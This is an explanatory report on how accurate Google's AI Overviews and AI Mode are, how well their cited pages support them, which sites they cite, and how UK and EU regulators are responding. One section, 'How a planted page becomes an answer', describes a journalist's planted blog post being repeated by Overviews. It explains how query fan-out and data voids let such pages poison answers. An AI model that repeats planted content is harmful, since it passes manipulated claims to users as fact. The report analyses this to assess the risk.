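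The gap between the features was widest when the question contained a mistake. The researchers asked, for instance, about the result of "yesterday's" Senate vote on a children's safety bill when there had been no vote. AI Mode rejected false premises about 80% of the time, and Overviews about half the time. When the researchers asked about a nonexistent Supreme Court decision on student data privacy "last Thursday", an Overview described a unanimous ruling and named a defendant.

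These percentages are rough because the tests of current facts, news and false premises used 280 prompts in total, spread over both features and both kinds of account. Some of the rates may be based on a few dozen answers. The researchers also chose the false premises to provoke errors. But Overviews did no better on questions about who currently holds an office than on SimpleQA, whose questions are far less ordinary. This weakens the idea that Overviews would do much better than 91% on more realistic questions.

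Common Sense Media also repeated history questions and found that 43% of the repeats differed in a way that mattered, such as in accuracy or depth. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get answers of different quality.

AI Mode also came first in an earlier test, in the summer of 2025, when The Washington Post and a group of librarians put 30 difficult questions to nine AI tools. It scored 60.2 out of 100, ahead of ChatGPT with GPT-5 at 55.1, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Most Accurate Free AI Revealed... ChatGPT Ranks Second, Who Is No.1?*. The questions targeted known weaknesses, including image recognition and recent events, so the score doesn't show how accurate AI Mode is in everyday use. The Post advised readers to start with AI Mode rather than AI Overviews, and Jordan News repeats this advice in *5 Tips for Getting Better Answers from Artificial Intelligence*.

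The British consumer organisation Which? used more typical questions, asking six tools 40 of them about subjects such as personal finance, consumer rights and travel. Its experts graded the answers. Overviews scored 70 out of 100, one point behind the winner, Perplexity, and six ahead of ChatGPT, as National Technology News reported in *Which? research finds AI tools giving 'inaccurate and risky advice'*. The score combines accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so a score of 70 does not mean that 30% of the answers were wrong.

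### Compared with ordinary search results

Whether a 9% error rate is good depends on how often people make mistakes using the ranked results, which Oumi didn't test, as The Decoder points out. There seems to be no published error rate for featured snippets or top-ranked pages on the same questions. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* compares the two features on baby care and pregnancy, but it measures qualities such as consistency, relevance and safety warnings, not agreement with reference answers. Agnoli and colleagues did grade medical Overviews against criteria written by physicians, which is a different and more demanding test.

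One experiment compared AI summaries with links, but only on propaganda. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread. Half of the questions were worded as if the false story were true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, taken together, left the false story unchallenged more often than the first page of links did.

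That result is less damaging to Google than it sounds, because Google's Overviews debunked the false stories most of the time. Bing's summaries usually failed to, so Bing may account for much of the difference. The standard for links was also generous. A results page passed if it had at least one relevant link that did not simply repeat the falsehood, whether or not a reader would have chosen it.

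OpenAI's quality check of SimpleQA provides the closest thing to a human baseline. A third trainer looked up answers to 1,000 of the questions and disagreed with the reference answer 4.1% of the time, after Wei and colleagues corrected the automatic grader's mistakes. Most of those disagreements came from faulty questions, and only 13 of the 1,000 answers were the trainer's own errors. By the same standard, Overviews were wrong about twice as often as the trainer. The comparison favors the trainer somewhat, because OpenAI had already removed every question on which the first two trainers disagreed. The trainer was also paid and had to cite a source, whereas an ordinary searcher may check only the first link.

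## Whether the cited pages support the answer

In March 2025 Google wrote that Overviews "include links to web content that supports the information presented". Outsiders can test this by checking whether the linked pages state or imply the claims in an Overview. They don't need a reference answer known to be true, so they can test ordinary searches, such as what time a sports event starts.

Truth and support can combine in four ways:

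| | A cited page supports the claim | No cited page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A linked article confirms it. | The ticket company AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival. The linked pages name only other sellers. |
| **False** | Glue keeps cheese on a pizza. A joke on Reddit recommends it. | There is no record of Yo-Yo Ma entering the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The linked site lists him. |

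The AXS example assumes that the company did sell the tickets, which the original study didn't need to check. Someone who opens the links will catch the mistake about Yo-Yo Ma, but may wrongly doubt the claim about AXS. Checking the source of the glue claim reinforces the error, because the source contains the same claim. Some cases don't fit a single category, such as the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley museum, which a linked Wikipedia page both supported and contradicted.

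### Splitting an answer into claims

An Overview may make a dozen factual assertions, and its links may support only some of them. Xu and colleagues therefore split the 7,583 Overviews from their trending searches into atomic claims, which are single factual assertions that make sense on their own. They used a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, and instructed it to split sentences containing several facts, replace pronouns with names, and drop headings and repetitions.

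One Overview was about the 2026 National Football League draft, where teams choose new players. Grok turned its few lines into 13 claims, including that the draft would run from April 23 to 25 in Pittsburgh, that Round 1 would start at 8 p.m. on the Thursday, and that ABC would broadcast it. The list shows two weaknesses in the method. It omits ESPN, which the Overview named first among the broadcasters, and it counts nearly the same fact twice, because one claim puts the first round on Thursday night and another gives its exact time.

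Two graduate students compared the claims Grok had extracted from 100 Overviews with the original text. They found that 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty and that Grok had missed 273 facts, about one in six. Nobody knows whether the cited pages support the facts Grok missed more or less often than the rest.

Xu and colleagues also told Grok to leave out opinions, advice and instructions. In an answer about weeds, "spread a herbicide in early spring" is an instruction, so it might not have been checked, even though it is the sentence a gardener would act on. Their results therefore cover factual statements and may not hold for advice.

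### Comparing each claim with the pages

Xu and colleagues' program downloaded the cited pages, except those on social platforms, and extracted the main text. Grok then received all the claims from one Overview together with the full text of every page it had downloaded for that Overview. It gave each claim one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page states it directly | Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. An article reports this. | 84.6% |
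| Vague | The pages support it in broader or less exact terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. One page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the usual length of the show. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree | *Good Grief* was Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a feature director. Netflix dates the film to 2024, but The Hollywood Reporter to 2023. | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon. The page describes a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. | 2.7% |
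| Omitted | No page mentions it | AXS has tickets for Coachella 2026. The pages mention the festival's own site and StubHub. | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count Clear and Vague claims as supported and the other three kinds as unsupported. The label names can mislead. For example, a claim counts as "Incorrect" if a cited page contradicts it, even if the page is out of date and the claim is true.

Deciding which claims count as supported is partly subjective. Ambiguous claims count as unsupported even though one page backs them, and counting them as supported would lower the unsupported share from 11.0% to 9.6%. Vague claims count as supported, although in the Oscars example no page gave an end time for the 2026 ceremony. Counting only Clear claims as supported would raise the unsupported share to 15.4%.

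To test Grok's labels, two people rechecked 100 claims, 20 for each label, and agreed with Grok on 98. They agreed with all 60 unfavourable labels. The two labels they disagreed with, one Clear and one Vague, were too favourable.

This is a good result, but 20 claims is a small sample for a label that covers 85% of the data. With one mistake in 20, the true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. If 5% of all the claims that Grok labeled Clear were unsupported, the total share of unsupported claims would rise from 11% to over 15%. The total might also stay at 11%, because the correct label for the one claim that Grok wrongly labeled Clear may have been Vague.

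### One claim in nine, but more than half of answers

Grok labelled 98,020 claims from 7,491 Overviews and found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. The other 92 Overviews either contained no factual claims or linked only to social platforms. Claims that no cited page mentioned were 2.6 times as common as claims that a cited page contradicted.

The result looks worse when counted by answer rather than by claim. The cited pages supported nearly nine in ten claims, but 58.1% of Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

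The median answer contains 12 claims. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of being supported, all 12 would be supported about 25% of the time (0.89^12). The observed rate is 42%, which suggests that unsupported claims are concentrated in some Overviews.

Differences in length explain some of that gap, because short Overviews are more likely to be fully supported. If half of the Overviews had four claims and half had 20, and errors were independent, 36% would be fully supported. The worst answers are stronger evidence that errors cluster. In 205 Overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims. If errors were independent, this would happen to about one in 10,000 answers with 12 claims, so hardly any of the 205 should have been that length. Very short answers can fall below half by chance, but they are unlikely to account for all 205.

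Unsupported claims are likely to cluster because one mistake can affect several claims. If the system had the wrong week for the football draft, for example, several of the 13 claims would fail together. Overviews with any unsupported claims had 2.5 on average. A reader who finds one claim that the links don't support therefore has some reason to doubt the rest of that answer.

### What could move the 11%

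Xu and colleagues did not read pages on nine social platforms, including Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, because these sites often require a login and block automated visitors. About one link in seven led to such a page. A claim that came from a YouTube video would therefore have appeared to have no source.

To see how much this could matter, Xu and colleagues assumed that when an Overview linked to at least one social page, the social pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in it. This moved 5,658 claims to supported and lowered the unsupported share to about 5.3%. The assumption is extremely generous. If an ordinary page contradicts a claim and a Facebook post supports it, the claim is Ambiguous under Xu and colleagues' own rules and still counts as unsupported. If only the claims that no page mentioned are moved to supported, the unsupported share is about 6.7%.

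The true effect could be much smaller. The cleared claims were 60% of all the missing or contradicted ones, but perhaps 60% of all claims also came from Overviews with social links, since each Overview has about eight links and one in seven leads to a social platform. In that case, unsupported claims would be no more common in those Overviews than in the others, and the unread pages would explain little. Xu and colleagues don't report what share of all claims came from Overviews with social links.

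Live information also left some claims unsupported. The cited pages supported only 48% of claims in answers to climate searches, which were mostly about the weather. Google takes temperatures and rain chances from a data feed, and the forecast pages it links to change constantly. Xu and colleagues often downloaded those pages hours or days later, when the numbers were different. Announcements of school closures had the same problem. These changes explain some of the worst individual answers but have little effect on the overall unsupported share, because only 128 of the Overviews were about climate. Leaving those out would lower the share to roughly 10%.

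The test also favoured Google by passing a claim if any of the cited pages backed it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page. A reader is unlikely to open eight pages to check one sentence. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, a 2023 study of four earlier AI search tools, also checked individual links. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, it found that only about 75% of the links supported the statement they accompanied, and that about half of the statements had no supporting link. Those tools are too old to stand in for Overviews, but the results show how often a link can fail to support the sentence beside it.

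The stricter test became the more relevant one after Xu and colleagues finished collecting data in April 2026. In May, Budaraju (2026) announced changes in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that put more links directly beside the text. Agnoli and colleagues checked statements against their own links in September, but only for medical questions, and they estimate that 57% of those statements had support.

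Xu and colleagues call the 9.6% of claims that were missing or contradicted a "conservative ceiling" on Google's real failures. That is too confident, because it allows for the live data but not for claims that Grok may have passed too easily. A range of about 5% to 15% is easier to defend. Even at 5%, the cited pages would fail to support one claim in 20, although the links give the impression that the whole text is supported.

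### Why Oumi found much less support

Webb reports that in Oumi's study of factual test questions, the linked sources supported 67% of the 4,876 claims in 1,609 Overviews from February 2026, compared with 89% in Xu and colleagues' study.

Much of the difference probably comes from how much of each page the checker saw. A link in an Overview can point to a particular passage, which the browser highlights when the page opens. Oumi compared the claims with those passages, which is closer to what a hurried reader does. Xu and colleagues used the whole page, which is closer to what a patient reader could find. If the relevant fact was two paragraphs below the highlighted passage, Oumi's method would count the claim as unsupported, while Xu and colleagues' method would count it as supported.

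The questions differed too, since Oumi asked about obscure facts and Xu and colleagues asked mostly about sports and entertainment. Oumi's checking model may also be strict. Webb writes that in a hand-checked sample of 25 accurate Overviews, about 3% of the model's judgements were wrong in one direction and none in the other. Agnoli and colleagues tested an older, public version on 100 medical statements. It disagreed with human coders on 19, and in 16 of those the coders thought the page did support the statement.

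Despite the gap between 67% and 89% in the share of claims supported, the two studies found similar results for whole answers. In Oumi's study, 39% of Overviews were both correct and fully supported, close to the 42% that Xu and colleagues found fully supported. Oumi's answers averaged only three claims each, so they had fewer chances to include an unsupported one. At Oumi's rate, a 12-claim answer would be fully supported less than 1% of the time if errors were independent. The share of answers with an unsupported claim is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many claims the answers contain.

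### The rise from 37% to 56%

In Oumi's most quoted finding on support, the share of answers that were correct but not fully backed by their links rose from 37% in October 2025 to 56% in February 2026, as Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) quotes a New York Times passage that calls such answers "ungrounded".

News reports, including The Decoder's, give 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers. In Webb's own account, they are shares of all answers, right and wrong, to the 158 questions with usable Overviews in both rounds. As shares of the correct answers, the figures are about 42% and 60%. The figure still rises, and the larger February set gives a similar 57%.

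A jump of 19 points is about 30 of the 158 questions, which is too many to be due to chance. The gain in accuracy over the same period was about eight questions, which could be. But the 158 questions are less than 4% of the benchmark, and the Overviews that Oumi had to exclude may have changed differently.

Gemini 3 may also have written longer answers, which could make the links seem worse even if each claim was as well supported as before. If the links back 90% of claims and errors are independent, 73% of three-claim answers are fully supported, but only 59% of five-claim answers are. Webb does not give the number of claims per answer for the two versions, so the rise is good evidence that more answers contained something unsupported, but weaker evidence that the average claim had less support.

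### How an answer can be right when its links are not

Overviews could become more accurate while their links backed them less fully partly because Oumi graded accuracy only on the detail the question asked for, but graded support on every claim in the answer. An Overview might name the right winner of an engineering award, link to a page that confirms it, and add an unsupported claim about the winner's career. Oumi would grade it correct but not fully supported.

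The 56% may therefore include responses whose links let readers verify the main answer. The Times wrote that ungrounded responses make accuracy "challenging to check", which is true of the extra details but may not be true of the fact the reader wanted. Webb doesn't report how often the links supported that fact, which would be the most useful number.

A model can also answer from memory, and may correctly state a fact it learned in training even when no retrieved page contains it. Google's system then has to find a link for a sentence that didn't come from any of the pages, and may choose one that is only on the same subject. Google's tests without search, which TechSpot mentions, suggest that Gemini 3's memory is unreliable but probably often good enough. A newer model that remembers more would tend to be right more often, but its answers would be no easier to check. Webb suggests another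 possibility, that models trained to reason at length add more unsupported material.

A claim may sometimes have support that the reader can't see. Webb concedes that Google's model may use other parts of a cited page, or pages that the Overview never shows. Google leaves out some supporting pages to keep the layout clear, so claims must at least occasionally come from pages the reader isn't shown.

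Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between the accuracy of medical answers and their support from the cited pages. They consider similar explanations but say they cannot distinguish between them. That would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without search.

According to Webb's figures from Oumi's data, the cited pages supported about two-thirds of the claims in correct Overviews and about half of those in wrong ones. Missing support is therefore a reason for some suspicion, but most of the answers with an unsupported claim still gave the right fact.

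### Credible pages don't guarantee support

Xu and colleagues conclude that a cited site's credibility was largely unrelated to whether its pages supported the answer, so linking to more credible sites might not make the answers better supported. They scored each site's credibility using ratings of news sites by experts and the public.

This makes sense because even an excellent page may not contain a detail that the model added. The Classical Music Hall of Fame is presumably the best authority on its own members, but the Overview about Yo-Yo Ma contradicted it. Netflix and The Hollywood Reporter, which readers would normally trust, disagreed about the date of *Good Grief*. The pages behind the poor result for weather searches included US government forecasts.

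Across topics, there is some sign that claims are better supported when the cited sites are more credible. The cited pages supported 94.8% of claims about health, 93.7% about politics and 91.8% about science, and the sites cited for all three had above-average credibility scores. Shopping was low on both measures, with 85.9% of claims supported after Xu and colleagues removed live product listings. They suggest that support is highest where authoritative written material is plentiful, and that Google may set a stricter standard for health and money. But some topics have very few Overviews (74 for health and 23 for shopping), so the ranking is rough.

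If source quality and support are mostly independent, choosing better sites would give readers better pages to open but leave much of the 11% in place. To reduce it, Google would have to change how the model writes or how the system matches links to sentences, for instance by deleting sentences with no good match.

### AI Mode

Nobody seems to have published a claim-by-claim test of whether the pages AI Mode cites support its answers. The closest is Common Sense Media's mid-2026 analysis of more than 2,100 links from AI Mode and AI Overviews, which found that both features treated forum and social media posts as equal in authority to medical institutions. That finding is about the credibility of the sources. It doesn't show whether they support the answers, because a forum post can still support the sentence that cites it.

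The results for Overviews are a poor guide to AI Mode. Google trained the AI Mode model to favour statements that the retrieved pages support, which could raise the share of supported claims. But AI Mode also tends to write longer answers, which have more chances to include an unsupported claim. If 89% of claims were supported and errors were independent, only 3% of answers with 30 claims would be fully supported. That figure would be higher if errors clustered in some answers, though nobody knows by how much. The same arithmetic applies to the full-length Overviews that Google began showing for some searches in August 2026, after both Oumi and Xu and colleagues had collected their data.

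Google's November 2026 document, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, covers both features and includes advice for website owners whose content an answer has misattributed. That advice may help correct individual mistakes, but it doesn't show how common they are. Xu and colleagues have published their code and the instructions they gave to Grok, and both should work on AI Mode's answers with little change. Collecting the answers would be harder, as would downloading the linked pages before time-sensitive content, such as the weather, changes.

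## Which pages are cited

The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected in spring 2026 had a median of eight links and a maximum of 32. On average, 29.8% of the sites an Overview cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, and 31.5% were among the first five results.

In data that Aral and colleagues collected in 2024 and 2025, half of the Overviews on Covid had no links, compared with 8% of those on other subjects.

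### How far the citations depart from the results

The 31.5% figure makes the gap look wider than it is, because an Overview with eight citations would score only 63% even if it cited all of the top five sites. At 31.5%, a typical Overview cites two or three of them. Agnoli and colleagues found something similar for medical questions, where Overviews cited 44.4% of the top five pages. Those pages made up only 27% of all the Overviews' citations.

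On the other hand, the 29.8% figure for cited sites missing from the first page of results probably understates the gap. Xu and colleagues compared sites, not pages, so if the results listed one YouTube video and the Overview cited another, the two counted as a match. The first pages in their study also had about 32 links each, far more than the ten or so ranked results, which made matches more likely. Those links presumably included video boxes, forum threads and social media posts.

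Grossman and colleagues also compared the sources of ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), which summarises several studies of citations, the average overlap was below 0.2 on the Jaccard index. This index divides the number of sources two lists share by the total number of different sources across the two. For two lists of eight sources, an overlap below 0.2 means they share fewer than three.

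Query fan-out could produce a gap of this size on its own. Suppose Google runs a gardener's question about a weedy lawn along with three narrower searches, and the Overview cites two different pages from each of the four. Only two of the eight citations would come from the results the gardener can see. The other six would appear in those results only if they also ranked for the original question.

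The kinds of pages that Google added fit this explanation. Of the links to sites missing from the first page, 3.4% led to social media, forums or video platforms, compared with 18.5% of the links to sites that were on it. Someone who searches for an athlete's name gets the athlete's Instagram profile and some video clips. If the model then searches for the athlete's injury or contract, it will mostly find articles. But Google might also have taken these pages from further down the results for the original search. Outsiders can't tell which from an ordinary results page, because it doesn't show the model's extra searches.

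None of these overlap figures apply to AI Mode, which routinely uses fan-out and whose links may overlap less with the ranked results. Citations can also change when someone repeats a search. The model writes the extra queries itself, and if it words them differently, the search engine will return a different pool of pages.

### Are the cited sites more credible or less?

The two largest studies disagree about the credibility of the sites that Overviews cite. Aral and colleagues found that Overviews cited significantly fewer high-credibility sites, and significantly more low-credibility ones, than appeared in traditional results. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in Overviews were more credible than those on the rest of the page. The two studies used different kinds of credibility score and counted different links.

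Aral and colleagues took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates the credibility of news outlets as high, medium or low. They merged medium and low into one "low" category. Merging the two can make a list of sources look worse when it has arguably improved. For example, if seven of ten ranked results are rated high and three low, while an Overview cites six sources rated high and four rated medium, the merged "low" share rises from 30% to 40%, even though the Overview cites no site that was originally rated low.

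The ratings are also open to dispute. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) points out that the credibility tier combines a site's record of factual reporting with its political bias, its traffic and the press freedom of its country, so a careful newspaper can lose points because its country has little press freedom.

Xu and colleagues used PC1, which scores 11,520 news sites from 0 to 1. Its creators combined several sets of ratings by experts and the public into the single number that best captures what the ratings have in common. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. A continuous score can distinguish between outlets that a three-tier system would put in the same tier. The pages cited in Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the links on the first page.

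The type of score doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. When Xu and colleagues switched to Media Bias/Fact Check's rating for factual reporting, the Overviews' sources still scored higher. But PC1 is partly based on that rating, so this is not an independent check. The one independent measure they tried, which estimates a site's reliability from the links between news sites, showed no significant difference.

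What matters more is how far down the page the comparison goes. Xu and colleagues repeated it search by search, each time counting a different part of the first page:

| First-page links counted | Average score of cited pages | Average score of first-page links | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
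| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| All links, counted equally | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |
| All links, each counting half as much as the one above | 0.728 | 0.744 | −0.016 |
| All links, each counting 80% as much as the one above | 0.728 | 0.707 | +0.021 |

The average for the cited pages differs slightly between rows because each comparison uses only searches with a scored site on both sides.

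The result reverses because credibility falls sharply down the page. When all links count equally, those below tenth place contribute more than two-thirds of the average on a page of 32 links. If each link counts half as much as the one above, the first three carry almost nine-tenths of the weight and those below tenth place carry hardly any. If each link counts 80% as much as the one above, the first three carry about half.

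Readers pay most attention to the top few results, so comparisons that give those results more weight better reflect what an Overview replaces. The differences in these comparisons are small. The gap of 0.017 for the first three links is about an eighth of the gap between Reuters and The New York Times. The sites cited in Overviews are therefore about as credible as the ones a reader would otherwise have opened, or possibly slightly less. Overviews' large advantage in the full-page comparison comes mainly from links near the bottom, which few people would have clicked.

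However, Xu and colleagues gave more weight to the first links in the results but counted every citation in an Overview equally, even though readers may see only two or three of them without clicking a button. Weighting the citations by position too would make the Overviews look better if Google puts its most credible sources first, and worse if it puts them last.

This also helps explain Aral and colleagues' result, if their traditional results were mostly the ranked list without the clutter that filled Xu and colleagues' pages. It can't be the full explanation, because Overviews were still slightly ahead when Xu and colleagues counted the first ten links. The remaining difference between the studies may come from the queries, which were mostly general questions in one study and trending sports and entertainment searches in the other, or from changes Google made between 2025 and 2026. Aral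 and colleagues had so many results that even a trivial difference could be statistically significant.

Both studies also left out a large share of the links. Media Bias/Fact Check had ratings for only about a fifth of the sites in Aral and colleagues' data. PC1 covered 60% of the citations and 49% of the first-page links in the other study. The scores were designed for news, so a football league's official site may have none, and many gardening sites probably don't either. Aral and colleagues' finding that Overviews cite fewer left-leaning sites, and more centrist and right-leaning ones, is also based on the rated fifth of sites.

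Cited sites that were missing from the first page of results scored slightly higher for quality than cited sites that appeared there. Among sites with a PC1 score, a measure of source quality, the averages were 0.757 and 0.724.

### Big sites and small ones

The studies also seem to disagree about whether Overviews favor large sites. Aral and colleagues found that Overviews link to the thousand most popular websites more often than traditional results do, and to obscure sites less often. They worry that this will concentrate traffic on a few large publishers. In Xu and colleagues' data, however, the five most-cited sites received 20% of the Overviews' citations, while the five most common sites on the first page of results had 47% of its links.

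Both findings can be true because Aral and colleagues measured how popular each site is worldwide, while Xu and colleagues measured how often the same sites recurred. An Overview that cites eight well-known newspapers would look concentrated by the first measure and varied by the second. In the newer study, the first pages of results also linked so often to a handful of social platforms that almost any list would look varied by comparison.

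YouTube was the most-cited site, with 5.5% of citations, followed by Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram. USA Today, with 2.8%, was the only news outlet in the top five. More than half of the cited sites appeared only once in the 40 days.

### Forums, videos and social media

Xu and colleagues found that user-generated content made up 14.2% of the citations in AI Overviews, compared with 49.9% of the links on the same first pages of results. Critics of AI Overviews often point to their use of such content, and Oumi's count of the links in its test answers put Facebook second and Reddit fourth among the most-cited sites.

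A site can rank high with a small share of citations. Facebook was third in Xu and colleagues' list with 3.7%, and Reddit had 0.9%. Oumi's obscure factual questions may also have led Google to cite amateur pages more often, since a Facebook fan group may be one of the few places where people discuss an old television programme.

The 49.9% figure covers all 32 or so links, not just the top results, so position matters here as it does in the credibility comparison. If most of the social media links were in boxes far down the page, a reader who looked only at the first few results would have seen a much smaller share of user-generated content. Xu and colleagues don't report the share for the top three or five links.

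The share in Overviews varied by topic, from 9% for climate and 11% for health to 29% for beauty and fashion, though the beauty figure is based on only 52 links. That pattern is sensible, since a video by someone who has used a hair dryer may be the best source on it but would be a poor source on a drug interaction. A low share of citations doesn't answer Common Sense Media's complaint that Google treats forum posts and medical institutions as equal in authority, because the complaint is about how the answers present these sources.

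The text of an Overview may also rely on social media less than its links suggest. Huang and colleagues compared five AI systems on 11,000 real queries. According to *User First Intelligence*, they found that the social media pages cited in Google's Overviews were under-represented in the summaries. Wikipedia was the most-cited site across the five systems and was over-represented in their text. Counting links is therefore only a rough way to measure which sources shape an answer.

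YouTube is hard to categorize as a source because hospitals and broadcasters publish there alongside amateurs, so a citation to it gives almost no indication of whether the video is reliable. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) found that YouTube was the most-cited site in American health Overviews. The ten most-cited channels included The Infographics Show, a general entertainment channel, but not the Mayo Clinic's, even though Google cited the clinic's own website more than any other institution's.

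### Does Google favour its own sites?

Google owns YouTube and earns advertising revenue when people watch videos there. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's generative systems favoured content from sites the company owns, according to the summary in *User First Intelligence*. YouTube ranked first in two other sets of citations, which is consistent with this finding.

YouTube is by far the largest collection of public videos, so any search engine would link to it often, and frequent citations don't prove that Google deliberately promotes its own site. A fair test would compare how often Overviews and other companies' AI search tools cite YouTube for the same questions. Comparing Overviews with Google's own ranked results is less informative, because those could favour YouTube too. User-generated content makes up half of first-page links but a seventh of Overview citations, so Overviews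 are unlikely to cite YouTube much more heavily than the rest of the page links to it, at least for trending searches.

### How a planted page becomes an answer

The average credibility of cited pages is a poor guide to the worst cases. For example, the journalist Thomas Germain invented a hot-dog championship, and a single blog post about it was enough for Google to repeat the claim in its answer.

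Google ranks pages against each other, so when only one page in its index addresses a question, that page comes first even if it is weak. The model writes its answer from that page, and the corroboration step then finds the same page as support.

Fan-out could make the problem worse. A planted page has little chance of ranking for a broad question, such as which supplements help with sleep, because thousands of established pages compete for it, but it has a better chance with a narrow question about one new product. If the model generates that narrow question while answering the broad one, the planted page could enter the answer. This follows from how fan-out works, though it isn't clear how often it happens.

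The ranked results would also have listed Germain's post, but readers would have seen that the claim about a journalist's eating skills came from a blog, and could have discounted it. An Overview restates the claim in the same neutral tone it uses for established facts.

Google's reply that such searches are unrealistic is reasonable for the hot dogs, so planted pages probably add little to the overall error rate. The reply is less reassuring about deliberate manipulation, because someone who plants a page can choose a question that real customers will ask. The hot-dog question also seems to be the kind of "data void" in which Google says it limits Overviews. Software may have difficulty recognising such a void once it contains one confident, well-written page.

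Language models have also made such pages much cheaper to produce. Kakimov and colleagues tested Overviews on queries about subjects such as health and money. *User First Intelligence* reports that Google cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after accounting for how high each document ranked. Much AI-generated text may repeat accurate information from elsewhere. But if Google's system favors that style of writing, someone who wants to plant a claim can easily produce it with a language model.

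### What publishers can refuse

Until June 2026, a website owner who wanted to stay out of Overviews had to accept a less complete listing in ordinary search, or none. The "noindex" instruction removes a page from Google's results, and "nosnippet" keeps the page listed but removes its preview text. Google confirmed in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that its older controls for featured snippets and image previews also apply to Overviews. Xu and colleagues note that publishers who used such controls may be missing from their citation data.

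Another setting, Google-Extended, lets a site refuse to have its content used for training Google's Gemini models, but it did not keep pages out of AI Overviews. Sites set it in robots.txt, the file where they leave instructions for crawlers. PPC Land explains in *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* that under the newer control, Google still crawls and ranks the site but does not use its content in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the AI features of Discover, Google's news feed.

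Google announced this switch in June 2026 in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, first for some sites in the UK. It promised not to use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. By August, site owners in other countries, including the United States, were reporting that they could see the switch too, according to Herdl's *Search generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK*.

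A site that opts out loses all links and visits from the AI features, while the Overview still appears above its ranked result. Google can cite another site instead. If one gardening magazine withdraws its advice on crabgrass, a competitor with similar advice will probably take its place, and people searching won't notice. Opting out is more valuable to a publisher with information that nobody else has, or to a group large enough that its absence would make the answers noticeably worse.

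### The British rules

Google announced the switch the same day the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered it to offer one. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated June 3, 2026, gave Google six months to comply, so most of the order took effect on December 3. The order covers AI answers shown to people in the UK, but publishers anywhere in the world can use its protections.

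The order requires Google to let publishers withhold content from both the training of its AI models and the grounding of their answers. Publishers must be able to do this for a section of a site and, from March 2027, for a single page. Google may not lower a site's rank for opting out. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* add that such a site should keep its ordinary snippets, which removes the main drawback of the older controls. Google doesn't have to remove content that its models have already learned from.

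Google's first reports to publishers in June covered impressions, or how often a site's pages appeared in AI answers. The CMA also requires Google to report clicks and click-through rates, and to give publishers a way to identify visitors who came from an AI feature. Many publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google objected that people move between the two within the same conversation, and the CMA accepted combined figures.

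The rule on attribution is looser. Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit publishers' content clearly and accurately and to give readers a clear way to reach it, but it may also consider the user's experience, "design aesthetics" and the variety of sources. The order doesn't set a minimum number of links or a minimum share of claims that must be supported.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the final decision, describes an earlier, stricter proposal for guidance based on which content made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google replied that this could force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources, and that it already had good reasons to credit sites. The CMA dropped the phrase, agreeing that it was ambiguous and that such contributions are technically difficult to identify. They would indeed be hard to identify if Google matches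 pages to sentences after the model has written them.

The CMA also dropped a reference to publishing measurements of factual accuracy. It reasoned that Google's competitors would not have to publish theirs, so nobody could compare them, and that it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than similar services. This is a loss for readers, because outsiders can't produce an accuracy figure for ordinary searches. Google must still explain how it chooses which content to credit, how it monitors the accuracy of those credits, and what steps it takes to ensure and measure factuality. Its November 2026 document on attribution and factuality covers these subjects and may well be its response to the order.

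Some publishers asked for a formal way to complain about wrong attributions. The CMA decided that this would be too burdensome because Google's index includes billions of websites, and pointed to the existing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Publishers can also withdraw a page that Google misrepresents.

A separate British order, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), followed on June 17. It requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. This could affect YouTube if someone showed that Overviews favour it for reasons other than its usefulness.

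### The European investigation

The European Union has not yet issued a comparable order on AI answers. The European Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in December 2025, which was still under way at the end of October 2026. The investigation could lead to binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026).

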